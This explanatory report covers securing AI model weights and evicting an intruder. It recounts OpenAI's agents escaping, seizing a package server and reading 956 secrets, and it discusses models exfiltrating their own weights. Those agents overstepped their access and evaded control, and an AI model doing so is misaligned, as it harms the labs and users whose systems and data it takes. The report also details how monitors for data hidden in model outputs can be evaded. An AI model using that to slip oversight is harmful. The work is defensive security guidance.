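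The agents had permission to change Hugging Face's source code, so a clean rebuild also depended on the software being installed.

noze reports that the agents opened a pull request, or proposed change, to test the build pipeline. Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to its workflows. Its published packages and container images also matched their expected digests. A container image is a packaged program with the files it needs to run, and its digest is a hash of its contents, which changes if anyone alters them.

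This check is reliable only if the intruder could not alter the list of expected digests. It also can't detect malicious code added before the company built the package, because the expected digest would then come from the malicious version, so Hugging Face needed to review the source code and workflows as well as the finished files.

HiddenLayer found a modification to a container image in the agents' files but could not determine its purpose. The image may have been one the agents used for their own tools, or an internal one that Hugging Face never published. Checking published images would not rule out a change to an internal one, so any internal image used in the rebuild needed its own check.

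Hugging Face could not replace its databases as easily as its machines, because restoring older copies would have lost recent data. noze reports that the agents read an internal database but never wrote to it, and that network records rule out a bulk copy. If those records are complete, the company did not need to restore the database from a backup.

Hugging Face also concluded that the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content. In the version Schneier quotes, the company says the datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to the hacking tests. The agents had probably found some of what they were looking for, and Hugging Face could not recover those copies.

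## Model weights: limiting theft and responding to it

Hugging Face could not get back the datasets that OpenAI's agents had copied, and a lab could not get back stolen model weights either. Labs therefore try to stop a complete copy from leaving, or to slow the transfer enough for somebody to notice. People often describe how well labs do this using a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the American research organisation RAND (2024) published after interviewing more than 30 experts.

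### Five levels of security

RAND defines each security level (SL) by the attackers it should stop. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 also meets the requirements for SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists who attack at random | Multi-factor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, with copies monitored |
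| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protected processors, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight layers |

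RAND describes its highest security level, SL5, more cautiously than the four below it. A system at one of the lower levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of its attackers.

RAND also lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing an employee or breaking in with weapons. A very strong defence against one doesn't make up for a gap against another. *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentioned that researchers' own machines, including laptops, sometimes still held weights. Stealing such a laptop bypasses every control in the data centre.

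The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND describes its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and it did not set up a body to inspect labs. A lab that claims to meet a level is therefore giving its own opinion unless it has hired someone to test its security.

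### Work towards SL5

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. In 2025 *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay from the American think tank IFP, proposed a national programme to achieve it.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit, began work in March 2025. It wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft standard it published, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

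The draft calls for a research network with no outside connections. Inside it, "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models and the systems that need direct access to them, such as training systems. Programs in an enclave must have passed testing and carry a valid signature. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and staff must carry anything larger out on encrypted storage devices.

Enclaves in different buildings may not be directly connected by a network. This could make it impossible to train one model across several data centres, a problem Thiergart and colleagues list as unsolved. They focus on requirements such as buildings and chips because a lab that waits to start on these until it needs them will be years too late.

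The draft also counts a model that tries to copy out its own weights as an insider, but has no measures specific to that threat yet. That gap looks more serious after OpenAI's agents took control of the company's package server in June and July 2026. The draft credits senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic as contributors, but this doesn't mean either company has adopted it.

Limits on outgoing data protect weights because weights are large. They do little to protect the research ideas behind a model, some of which an employee could pass on in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) therefore sets out a separate five-level scale for these ideas and lists 44 ways to steal them.

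### What the labs have promised

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required security in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company changed that promise in February 2026, arguing that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the few specialists able to design new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic does not commit to SL4 on its own, but it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, which it calls ASL-3, and to fund research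 into much stronger ones.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for more dangerous models but uses its own list of controls instead of a RAND level. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework uses the RAND scale. It recommends levels from SL2 to SL4 depending on what a model can do, with the highest for models that could automate AI research. These levels are targets, so outsiders can't use them to judge how secure Google's systems are now.

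Outside checking is limited. Anthropic publishes risk reports with some passages removed, and aims to have independent experts review them. It assesses its own progress on its security goals. A reviewer may find weak arguments in a risk report, but testing the security itself requires people to try to steal the weights. RAND would require an elite outside team to attempt this from SL3 upwards.

Anthropic's security improvements may also come too late. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says it is plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic recommends SL4 for that stage, but its own target for a broad improvement in security is July 2027.

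### How long a copy takes

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. If an egress limit holds outgoing data to one megabyte a second:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000,000 bytes a second = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, copying one terabyte of model weights takes 100 days. The thief has to stay in the network undetected throughout, and the lab may release a better model before the copying is done.

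A thief can shorten the time needed to copy out the weights by compressing them first. Companies that compress models to run them more cheaply need the result to work immediately, but a thief can compress the weights further and repair the damage later with more training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They divided the weights into small groups, replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of patterns, and then compressed the remaining errors in the same way. After decompressing the weights, they retrained the model on about 0.01% as much text as its developer had used.

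They compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. Random weights given the same retraining scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing, so the compressed weights had kept most of the model's knowledge.

A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, did much worse. At about 1.5 bits its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, although Brown and colleagues had retrained it on only a twentieth as much text. They suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might still work after compression to 0.1 bits, but they tested only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not whether the model worked.

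The table applies these figures to the trillion-parameter model. The last column assumes a 5% chance each day that the lab notices the theft.

| Bits per parameter | Size | Time at 1 megabyte a second | Time at 10 gigabytes a day | Chance of finishing unnoticed at 10 gigabytes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (one byte) | 1,000 GB | 11.6 days | 100 days | 0.6% |
| 1.15 (tested on a small model) | 144 GB | 40 hours | 14.4 days | 48% |
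| 0.1 (speculative) | 12.5 GB | 3.5 hours | 30 hours | 94% |

A lab that bases its limit on the size of the full model may therefore have much less time than it thinks. Suppose it allows 10 gigabytes a day and takes two weeks to detect an intruder. The intruder can take 140 gigabytes in that time, which is 14% of the original weights but 97% of a copy compressed to 1.15 bits.

Brown and colleagues tried to train a model whose weights were harder to compress, but the compressed copy grew by only 3% to 10%. Lower limits and faster detection look more promising.

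The limit also has to apply to the combined output of all the machines. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, give the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each send out a different 10,000th of the weights, which is only 100 megabytes per server. If each server had its own limit of one megabyte a second, the thief would have the whole model in less than two minutes.

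Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025 with its ASL-3 protections. It called the limits preliminary and did not publish their values. It expected to eventually set them low enough that a thief would have great difficulty copying the weights before being caught.

The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about limits on how much data servers can send out. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, and others thought they would be ineffective and badly disrupt normal work. Who is right probably depends on what the servers send. Text is tiny compared with weights, but images and video are not. Brown and colleagues estimate that a user who receives ten pages of text a day gets 240,000 bits, and that adding one image a day raises this to more than 12 million. A lab could keep its limit low by creating images on separate machines that don't hold the main model's weights. Thiergart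 and colleagues suggest removing a model's private reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

### Checking answers for hidden data

A server that answers customers has to send data out, so an intruder who controls it can hide stolen data in the answers. Brown and colleagues consider a thief who has 200,000 fake customer accounts and can use a tenth of each answer for hidden data. For a model the size they assume for GPT-4, sending the full weights through text answers alone would take 6,000 days, or 188 days after 32-fold compression. If each account also received one image a day, sending the compressed weights would take less than four days.

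A lab can look for messages hidden in a model's answers by generating some of the answers again. A language model writes text in short fragments of words, called tokens (unrelated to login tokens). At each step the model calculates a probability for every fragment, and the server picks one using random numbers derived from a starting value called a seed. A second server with the same model, question and seed should make the same picks. If the first server has been choosing fragments to spell out a hidden message, some of its picks will differ from the second server's.

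Some picks differ even without tampering, because processors round numbers slightly differently depending on their load. When two fragments are almost tied, this can change which one is picked. Rinberg and colleagues measured how often this happens and used it to limit how much an intruder could hide among these ordinary differences. On a 30-billion-parameter model, they cut the usable capacity to less than 0.5%. Stealing one terabyte would then take more than 200 days instead of about one day. They report a false-alarm rate below 1% in one part of the paper and below 0.01% in another.

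These results depend on several assumptions:

- The second server is clean, and the intruder cannot alter the logs it works from.
- The intruder cannot predict which answers the lab will check.
- Every outgoing message is an answer to a recorded question.
- The intruder has no other way to get data out, such as varying the timing of answers or carrying off a disk.

An intruder who had spread as far as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 might well break the first assumption.

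The method also has trouble with patient thieves, who change so few fragments that no single answer looks suspicious. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, address this by adding up weak evidence over many answers. Their monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. After each answer it multiplies the score by:

1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious difference and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is an upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. Suppose *q* is 5% and λ is 10. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 10.5, and any other answer halves it. For honest traffic the average multiplier is:

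0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1

The score therefore does not tend to grow unless suspicious answers become more common than they should be. The monitor raises an alarm at 200, and honest traffic has at most a 1% chance of causing one, however long the monitor runs. This holds only while the questions, model and equipment stay similar to those used to measure *q*.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four models. When the intruder didn't know the seed, the monitor caught every simulated theft, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. It raised no false alarms. They also tested the 2025 method, set to raise an alarm at the first fragment it classed as dangerous. With that rule, the method missed all of these thefts and raised a false alarm on every run of honest traffic. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified when to raise an alarm, so this is partly a test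 of a rule that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues chose.

An intruder who knows the seed can limit changes to fragments where there is a near-tie, which is where differences also occur without tampering. On one model, the new monitor missed this kind of theft at every rate tested, up to about 0.03 bits per fragment.

That rate is far too slow for stealing weights. The 144-gigabyte copy would need about 38 trillion fragments, and the 200,000 fake accounts, each receiving ten pages per day, would take around 78 years to collect them. But a 256-bit signing key would fit in about 8,400 fragments, or some 6,300 words. Checking answers can help protect a model but does almost nothing for the keys on the same server, so the lab needs to keep those keys elsewhere.

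In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype of this kind of checking that runs on its production traffic. It had also begun signing all the text its models produce internally, which revealed one rare and harmless fault.

### Encryption and protected processors

A lab can encrypt its stored weights so that a thief who copies the files can't use them without the key. But a processor can't run a model on encrypted weights at any practical speed, so they must be decrypted first. On an ordinary server, the key and the decrypted weights are then both in memory, where an intruder with full control of the machine can copy either one.

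Confidential computing, which uses protected processors, is meant to close this gap. The weights stay encrypted until they reach the AI chip, which decrypts them internally and blocks the rest of the machine from reading its memory. Before releasing the key, the lab's key server requires a signed statement from the chip identifying the chip and the software it is running. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this approach as the next step, though RAND did not consider it ready for production use in 2024.

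Thiergart and colleagues find that current products still fall short. The protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips partly relies on the server's main processor, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights. An intruder might also be able to get data out by running several approved programs, each harmless on its own, in an unusual order.

The makers of these products generally exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. In October 2025, academic researchers published one such attack, called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments. With such keys they could forge the signed statement that customers rely on to confirm that an Nvidia chip is running in protected mode. A remote intruder couldn't do this, but a data centre technician might, so a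 lab that rents its computers still has to trust the data centre's operator.

After a suspected theft, a lab may re-encrypt its stored weights with a new key, as OpenAI may have done when it rekeyed its checkpoints in July 2026. The benefit depends on what the thief already has:

| The thief has | Effect of re-encrypting the weights and destroying the old key |
|---|---|
| A readable copy | None |
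| An encrypted copy and its key | None |
| An encrypted copy only | The thief can no longer steal the key that would open it |
| The key only | The key will not open the lab's remaining copies |

The last two rows are good reasons to do it quickly. The lab also has to find every backup, because a thief who has the old key can still decrypt a forgotten copy that was encrypted with it.

### Meta's and Mistral's leaked models

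RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Its examples are leaks from Meta and the French company Mistral. Both began with people who had been given the weights, so an egress limit at the developer would not have prevented them.

Meta released its LLaMA models to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta sent legal demands to websites that hosted the files or helped people download them. Some complied, which made copies less convenient to find, but copies remained plentiful because everyone who had already downloaded the weights could go on sharing them. Developers were soon building new models from the weights.

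In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The leaked version was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies a copy. Mensch didn't demand its removal, and jokingly suggested on the model's page that the poster might credit Mistral. Because the model was old, Mistral had less to lose than a company whose best model leaked.

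Neither company got its weights back. A state that stole a model would be even less likely to return it, and might never reveal that it had the model. None of the companies whose intrusions are covered earlier has reported the theft of a leading model's weights, though OpenAI has not said whether the agents on its research network could have accessed any.

### After a suspected copy

A lab that thinks someone may have copied its weights can first calculate the most data that could have left. If an intruder was in an enclave for nine days and the limit on outbound data was 10 gigabytes a day, at most 90 gigabytes can have gone out over the network. That rules out the full terabyte and the 144-gigabyte copy, but not the speculative 12.5-gigabyte one. The lab could reasonably conclude that the thief probably doesn't have a working model.

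The calculation has to start from the earliest date the intruder could have arrived, even if the logs don't go back that far. If outbound data is capped at 10 gigabytes a day and the intruder might have been there for 90 days, up to 900 gigabytes could have been stolen, even if the logs cover only the past nine days. This total is reliable only if the intruder couldn't have changed the cap, which is a good reason to enforce it in hardware. The lab might subtract ordinary traffic from the total, but it should subtract only the answers it has checked, since stolen data could be hidden in the rest.

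The lab should then warn the people who can act on the news. Cloud companies can look for an unfamiliar customer running a very large model, and the police or intelligence services may know more about the thief. Other labs may have the same intruder. The lab can warn these groups privately even if it is reluctant to announce a theft it hasn't yet confirmed.

A lab can more easily watch for a stolen model in use if it prepared before the theft. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit label in a model's weights, enough to record when and where a copy was stored. Adding the label took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it perfectly after further training. If each data centre had its own label, investigators could use the one in a stolen copy to decide where to look. The researchers tested the label on only one layer of one model, and did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove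 it.

The lab needs the suspect model's weights to read the label. If it can only query a suspicious service, it can compare the answers with its own model's, but this gives weaker evidence. The comparison may catch criminals who sell access, as Storm-2139 did, because they have to advertise, but it probably won't catch a spy agency that runs the model privately.

The lab also needs to reconsider any safety measure that depends on controlling the model, because the thief can retrain the copy to stop refusing dangerous requests. If the lab judged the model safe to offer because filters would block help with weapons, that judgement doesn't apply to the stolen copy. The thief can also use the copy to look for ways around the model's safety training and try them on the lab's public service, so the lab may need to strengthen that service even if the thief has lost all access to its network.

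### Who has to be told

California, New York and the EU have laws that may require a lab to report such an incident. Whether each law applies depends partly on the number of calculations used to train the model.

| | Who is covered | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Critical safety incidents, including access to or theft of weights that results in death or injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
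| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incidents, defined largely as in California | 72 hours |
| EU | Developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10^25 operations | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; five days for a serious security breach, including theft of weights, under the EU's voluntary code of practice |

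The weight-theft provision of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act counts a theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a spy agency copied a lab's best model, the lab might have no duty to report it under this law until somebody got hurt. By then it would be too late for most of the steps above. The EU's code comes closer to what other labs would need, because it lists the theft of weights as reportable in itself.

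The deadlines are also long compared with the speed of these attacks. OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets less than three hours after the first alert on 19 July. The legal reports are useful for oversight, but a lab that waits until its deadline to warn anyone will probably warn them too late.

### The cost to research

Strict security slows researchers down, and Anthropic has been fairly open about this. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two, and it postponed a trial of them to work on more ordinary improvements. By October it had built test versions of isolated research systems, mainly to measure how much they would reduce productivity. It has not published the result. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, but as of October it had put little work into the matching physical security.

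OpenAI accepted a similar tradeoff after its agents escaped. The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* reports that the company introduced stricter controls that reduced "research velocity". The controls might have slowed research less if OpenAI had been able to plan for them instead of introducing them in an emergency.

Anthropic's main argument against acting alone is that if a careful lab slows down and the others don't, the least careful lab may end up with the most advanced models. This is a fair reason for a lab not to promise SL5 whatever its competitors do. It is a much weaker reason to delay cheaper measures, and letting weights get stolen also helps a competitor.

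Much of the work at a lab can continue outside the strictest controls. Under the draft standard, researchers could run experiments on less sensitive models in the wider network, and only systems that need direct access to the most sensitive weights would go in an enclave. RAND's experts disagreed about whether a lab should cut the number of people authorised to access its weights to the low tens. RAND says better software could reduce the conflict between restricting access and doing research, since most researchers need to use a model or change it in defined ways but don't need to copy its files.

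For a lab that mainly serves text, I'd first set a low egress limit and ban storing weights on laptops. Neither should slow most researchers much, and after an intrusion the limit also lets investigators put an upper bound on how much data could have left. Full isolation is harder to justify for every model, but a lab that may want it in 2028 has to order the buildings and influence chip design well before then.

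## A containment and rebuild plan for an AI lab

A lab that has cut off access to its weights still has to get the intruder out. CISA published unusually detailed instructions for this in May 2021, after Russian spies entered US government networks through software made by SolarWinds. An AI lab can follow most of them, but it needs to take some steps in a different order because its intruder may be an AI agent running on the lab's own machines.

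### SolarWinds and CISA's instructions

Attackers added malicious code to several versions of Orion, a network monitoring program sold by SolarWinds, and customers installed them. The US government later attributed the campaign to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) describes how the attackers moved from office networks into Microsoft's cloud by taking over the systems that confirm the identities of an organisation's users to outside services.

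An Orion server can hold administrator credentials for much of a network, and in many cases the attackers may have had them for months. CISA tells agencies to assume that the attackers hold the server's most powerful credentials unless staff can confirm that all credential activity was harmless. Once attackers have administrator credentials or have forged logins, fixing individual accounts and servers "will likely not lead to the adversary's removal". An affected agency then has to rebuild all its identity services, and CISA often considers rebuilding everything the safest course.

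The instructions have three phases. Staff first work out how far the intrusion extends and prepare the network. They then remove the attackers in 11 steps, starting by disconnecting the network from the internet. CISA expects the disconnection to last three to five days. Finally, staff reconnect the network and watch for signs that the attackers are still there. CISA's companion note, *SolarWinds and AD M365 Compromise Risk Decisions for Leaders*, tells executives to give staff all the resources they need and to consider hiring a company that has dealt with such attackers.

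CISA insists on the order of the steps because organisations often get it wrong. The trade publication MeriTalk quotes Jermaine Roebuck, a CISA official, as saying that organisations have struggled with "the correct sequencing of actions". CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) announced two free tools. One is a database of countermeasures, such as revoking refresh tokens or removing certificates an intruder has added. The other builds a plan by matching these countermeasures to what investigators have found, so the plan will omit countermeasures for anything they missed.

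### Why agencies replaced one key twice

Immediately after disconnecting, agencies had to reset the password of krbtgt, an account in Active Directory, Microsoft's login system for office networks. They then had to wait for the change to finish and reset the password again. When a user logs in, Active Directory issues a ticket, which works much like a token. It protects the ticket with a key derived from the krbtgt password, so anyone with that key can forge tickets.

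Active Directory keeps the previous key as well as the current one, so that genuine tickets don't fail whenever the password changes. After a single reset, the stolen key becomes the previous key and forgeries still pass:

| | Current key | Previous key | Ticket forged with key 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cleanup | Key 1 (stolen) | Key 0 | Works |
| After the first reset | Key 2 | Key 1 | Works |
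| After the second reset | Key 3 | Key 2 | Fails |

A lab's own login system may automatically accept the last two signing keys. If it does, one rotation won't shut out an intruder who forges logins with a stolen key. The lab has to rotate twice or make every service explicitly delete the stolen key.

### The order of work

An AI lab could adapt CISA's sequence like this:

1. Staff move their discussions off the suspect network. CISA warns against using any compromised system to communicate about the cleanup, because the intruder may be reading it. The lab needs spare devices and accounts that don't depend on its normal login system.
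2. They preserve evidence by saving the memory of suspect machines and copying logs to an account the intruder can't reach. Later steps will destroy much of this evidence. If saving it would take more than a few minutes, step 3 should come first.
3. They block outgoing data and withdraw access to the weights, since nothing later in the plan can undo a theft of those.
4. They suspend suspect jobs. Disconnecting the network stops a person outside from giving commands, but an agent on the lab's cluster can carry on without any. It could read new keys as staff create them.
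5. They rebuild the login system and the root of trust on clean machines. Every later credential depends on these, so an intruder who still controlled them could undo the rest of the work.
6. They replace the signing keys and make every service reject the old ones. Until then, a forger can log in without a password.
7. They replace the other credentials, starting with those that can read or create more.
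8. They restore services a few at a time. Monitoring comes back first and AI agents last.
9. They watch for the intruder's return for weeks, because someone who has kept a way in may wait before using it.

CISA has agencies reset the krbtgt key before they reimage their machines. This order makes sense against a person outside the network, who can't collect the new key while the network is disconnected. A lab that suspects an agent inside its network should rebuild the login servers first, or reset the key again afterwards.

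The lab may not have to disconnect everything. CISA lets an agency keep unaffected systems running if it can identify every compromised machine and account with confidence. That is hard when an intruder has many stolen credentials, because activity under those logins looks like ordinary work. A lab that runs its customer-facing service on a separate network, with separate logins, has a much better case for keeping it running than one whose researchers and customers share a cluster.

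Machines that are switched off during the cleanup don't receive the changes, so a laptop that was off all week may reconnect with the intruder's program still on it. CISA suggests confining such machines to a restricted part of the network until staff have checked them.

### Watching first or acting at once

Staff who remove the first malicious program they find may warn an intruder who has others, and who can then switch to one of those, delete evidence or create new accounts. This is the main argument for watching quietly until staff know enough to remove everything together. Much of CISA's first phase is this kind of investigation. Agencies had until 16 July 2021, nine weeks after publication, or 90 days from finding the attackers' activity. The attackers had often been inside for months already, so a few more weeks might not have added much harm.

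Watching an intruder before shutting it out is risky because an AI agent can do a lot of damage in an afternoon. OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets within three hours of an alert. Watching also requires monitoring that the intruder can't alter, which a lab may not have at that point. And staff can keep finding reasons to collect more evidence, even while the intruder is copying files.

A lab can roughly compare the costs, as these illustrative figures show. Suppose watching the intruder would raise the chance of a complete eviction from 70% to 90%, and a failed eviction would cost $10 million. Watching is then worth up to $2 million. If each hour brings a 1% chance of a theft of weights that would cost $100 million, the expected loss is $1 million an hour, so the lab should watch for no more than two hours. If it first cuts off access to the weights, and the remaining expected loss is $20,000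 an hour, it can watch for about four days.

The lab should protect the weights immediately, then decide whether to keep watching the intruder in its other systems. Cutting off access to the weights may alert the intruder, but that is better than letting them copy the weights. Staff should agree in advance on what will end the monitoring, such as an attempt to reach a signing key or create a credential.

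### Six credentials and a loop

The order in step 7 depends on which credentials lead to others. Imagine a lab with six that an intruder may have stolen:

- K, the key that signs login tokens
- A, the cluster administrator's credential
- S, the master credential for the secrets store
- B, the build pipeline's credential
- D, an API key for a company that supplies data
- W, the key that decrypts stored weights

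In this graph, an arrow from one credential to another means that someone who holds the first can read or create the second:

```
K ----> A ----> W
^       |
|       v
+------ S ----> B ----> D
```

K leads to A because a forger can log in as an administrator and create a new administrator credential. A leads to S and W because an administrator can read both from the cluster. S leads to K and B because the secrets store contains both, and B leads to D because the build pipeline can read D.

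An intruder who has stolen only B can also get D, so the lab needs to replace both. It can revoke B before it stores a new D. An intruder with K, A or S can get all six by following the arrows.

K, A and S form a loop, and replacing them one by one fails even if staff revoke each old credential before issuing the new one:

1. Staff replace K and put the new key in the store. The intruder reads it with S.
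2. Staff replace A. The intruder uses the new K to forge a login and creates another administrator's credential.
3. Staff replace S. The intruder reads the new one as an administrator.

The intruder again has K, A and S. Starting with A or S wouldn't help, because the intruder could use another credential in the loop to get the replacement. This is the same race as in the Trivy case, but in a loop. Staff have to revoke K, A and S together before creating any replacement. They can then replace B, and then D. They can replace W at any time after the revocation.

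Revoking the loop also locks out the staff, who need K to log in and A to administer the cluster. The lab therefore needs an emergency credential that none of the six can read or create, such as a hardware key in a safe. Staff should use it only on a clean machine. If they discover during the incident that it doesn't work, they may be tempted to leave a stolen credential active.

The general rule is to group the credentials that can reach one another, cut all the credentials in a group at the same time, and work through the groups in the direction of the arrows. Mathematicians call such a group a strongly connected component. A computer can find every group among 5,000 credentials in well under a second.

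Drawing the arrows correctly is much harder. Suppose the build pipeline can also change programs that run with administrator rights on the cluster. That adds an arrow from B to A, which brings B into the loop. Staff who didn't know about that arrow would cut K, A and S but leave B working, and the intruder could use B to get the new A.

CISA suggests tracing potentially stolen credentials to the systems they accessed. Staff can then do the same for the credentials stored on those systems, and so on. Access logs show only what someone did, so staff also need to check permissions to find out what an intruder could have done.

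The lab can use the rebuild to remove the loop in which access to the secrets store lets an intruder forge logins, and forged logins give access to the store. If the lab keeps the login-signing key in a hardware security module, nobody can read the key from the store. But the store must also not contain a credential that can request signatures from the module, because an intruder could use it to forge logins without reading the key.

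### Choosing an algorithm for the new keys

Rotating a signing key doesn't protect against someone who can break the mathematics behind it, because a new key made with the same algorithm has the same weakness. Two announcements in the week of 30 November 2026 made this a practical concern for anyone creating keys.

The first was Anthropic's publication of a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. ML-DSA, the main new US signature standard, is lattice-based. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack would take vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which are already impractical. The panel expects the attack to improve. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards.

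On 2 December, US agencies warned about cryptography already in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current systems, but that the agencies did not consider these an immediate and widespread threat. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid, but would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

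A lab can't avoid an algorithm that hasn't been named, but it can choose each key's algorithm based on how hard the key would be to replace. Stern (2026) lists the algorithms approved for US national security systems, which include ML-DSA-87 for general signatures and LMS or XMSS for signing software and firmware.

| New key | Reasonable choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Login tokens | A strong algorithm that every service can already check, then ML-DSA-87 or a combination | The lab can replace this key again quickly |
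| Firmware and hardware roots of trust | LMS or XMSS | Replacement may mean buying new hardware |
| Stored weights | AES-256, with ML-KEM-1024 wherever a public key protects the AES key | A thief can keep an encrypted copy until someone finds a way to open it |

MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) wants firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust prioritized because they can be impossible to update later. Clevo's leaked firmware keys caused the same problem.

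LMS and XMSS rely on hash functions instead of lattices, but they are risky for a lab restoring from backups. Each signature uses up a one-time key. If staff restore the signing system from an old copy, it may reuse some of those keys, which can let an attacker forge signatures. The lab should keep the record of used keys inside the signing hardware and never restore it from a backup. SLH-DSA, another hash-based standard, avoids this problem, and Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* notes that Anthropic's attack doesn't affect it. However, its signatures are roughly 8 to 50 kilobytes, which is large for a token that programs send with every request.

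CIRG also encourages combining algorithms that rely on different mathematics. For example, a service could require both an RSA signature and an ML-DSA signature on each token, so a forger would have to break both algorithms. Programmers have to make sure the service rejects any token that lacks either signature, because otherwise a forger needs to break only the weaker algorithm.

An emergency is a bad time to introduce an algorithm that some services can't check. Their users would be locked out, and staff might switch off the check to restore access. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, warned that people who rush to change keys or algorithms are more likely to make a mistake. Ryan was writing about the lattice results, a day before the US warning, but the warning about rushing applies to other algorithms too. Matishak and Martin report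 that, for systems that can't be upgraded yet, the NSA's guidance suggests older algorithms with longer keys, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a temporary measure.

A lab that is rebuilding its root of trust should try to move to post-quantum cryptography at the same time. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* lists creating new roots of trust, reissuing certificates and re-signing software among the NSA's steps. A lab evicting an intruder may have to do all three anyway, and would have to repeat them if it migrated later.

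### Rotate or rebuild

For each system, staff have to decide whether to replace its credentials or rebuild it as well. A rebuild is worthwhile if:

reduction in the chance of the intruder's return × cost of a return > extra cost of rebuilding

The table uses invented figures for three systems:

| System | Extra cost of rebuilding | Cost if the intruder returns | Reduction in the chance of a return | Expected saving | Choice |
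|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public documentation site | $20,000 | $100,000 | 5 percentage points | $5,000 | Rotate |
| Research cluster | $600,000 | $20 million | 10 percentage points | $2 million | Rebuild |
| Login system | $200,000 | $100 million | 2 percentage points | $2 million | Rebuild |

Nobody will know the reduction precisely, so it may be more useful to calculate how large it must be to justify a rebuild. Dividing the extra cost by the cost of a return gives 20 percentage points for the documentation site, 3 for the research cluster and 0.2 for the login system. Staff don't need a good estimate for the login system, and should rebuild it unless they are almost certain that the intruder never altered it.

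For ordinary machines, CISA says staff should reimage any that the intruder altered, but may not need to reimage those where the intruder only read data. CISA also treats every credential seen on a compromised machine as at risk, and every system those accounts later entered as compromised. One infected laptop can therefore add many machines to the list of compromised systems.

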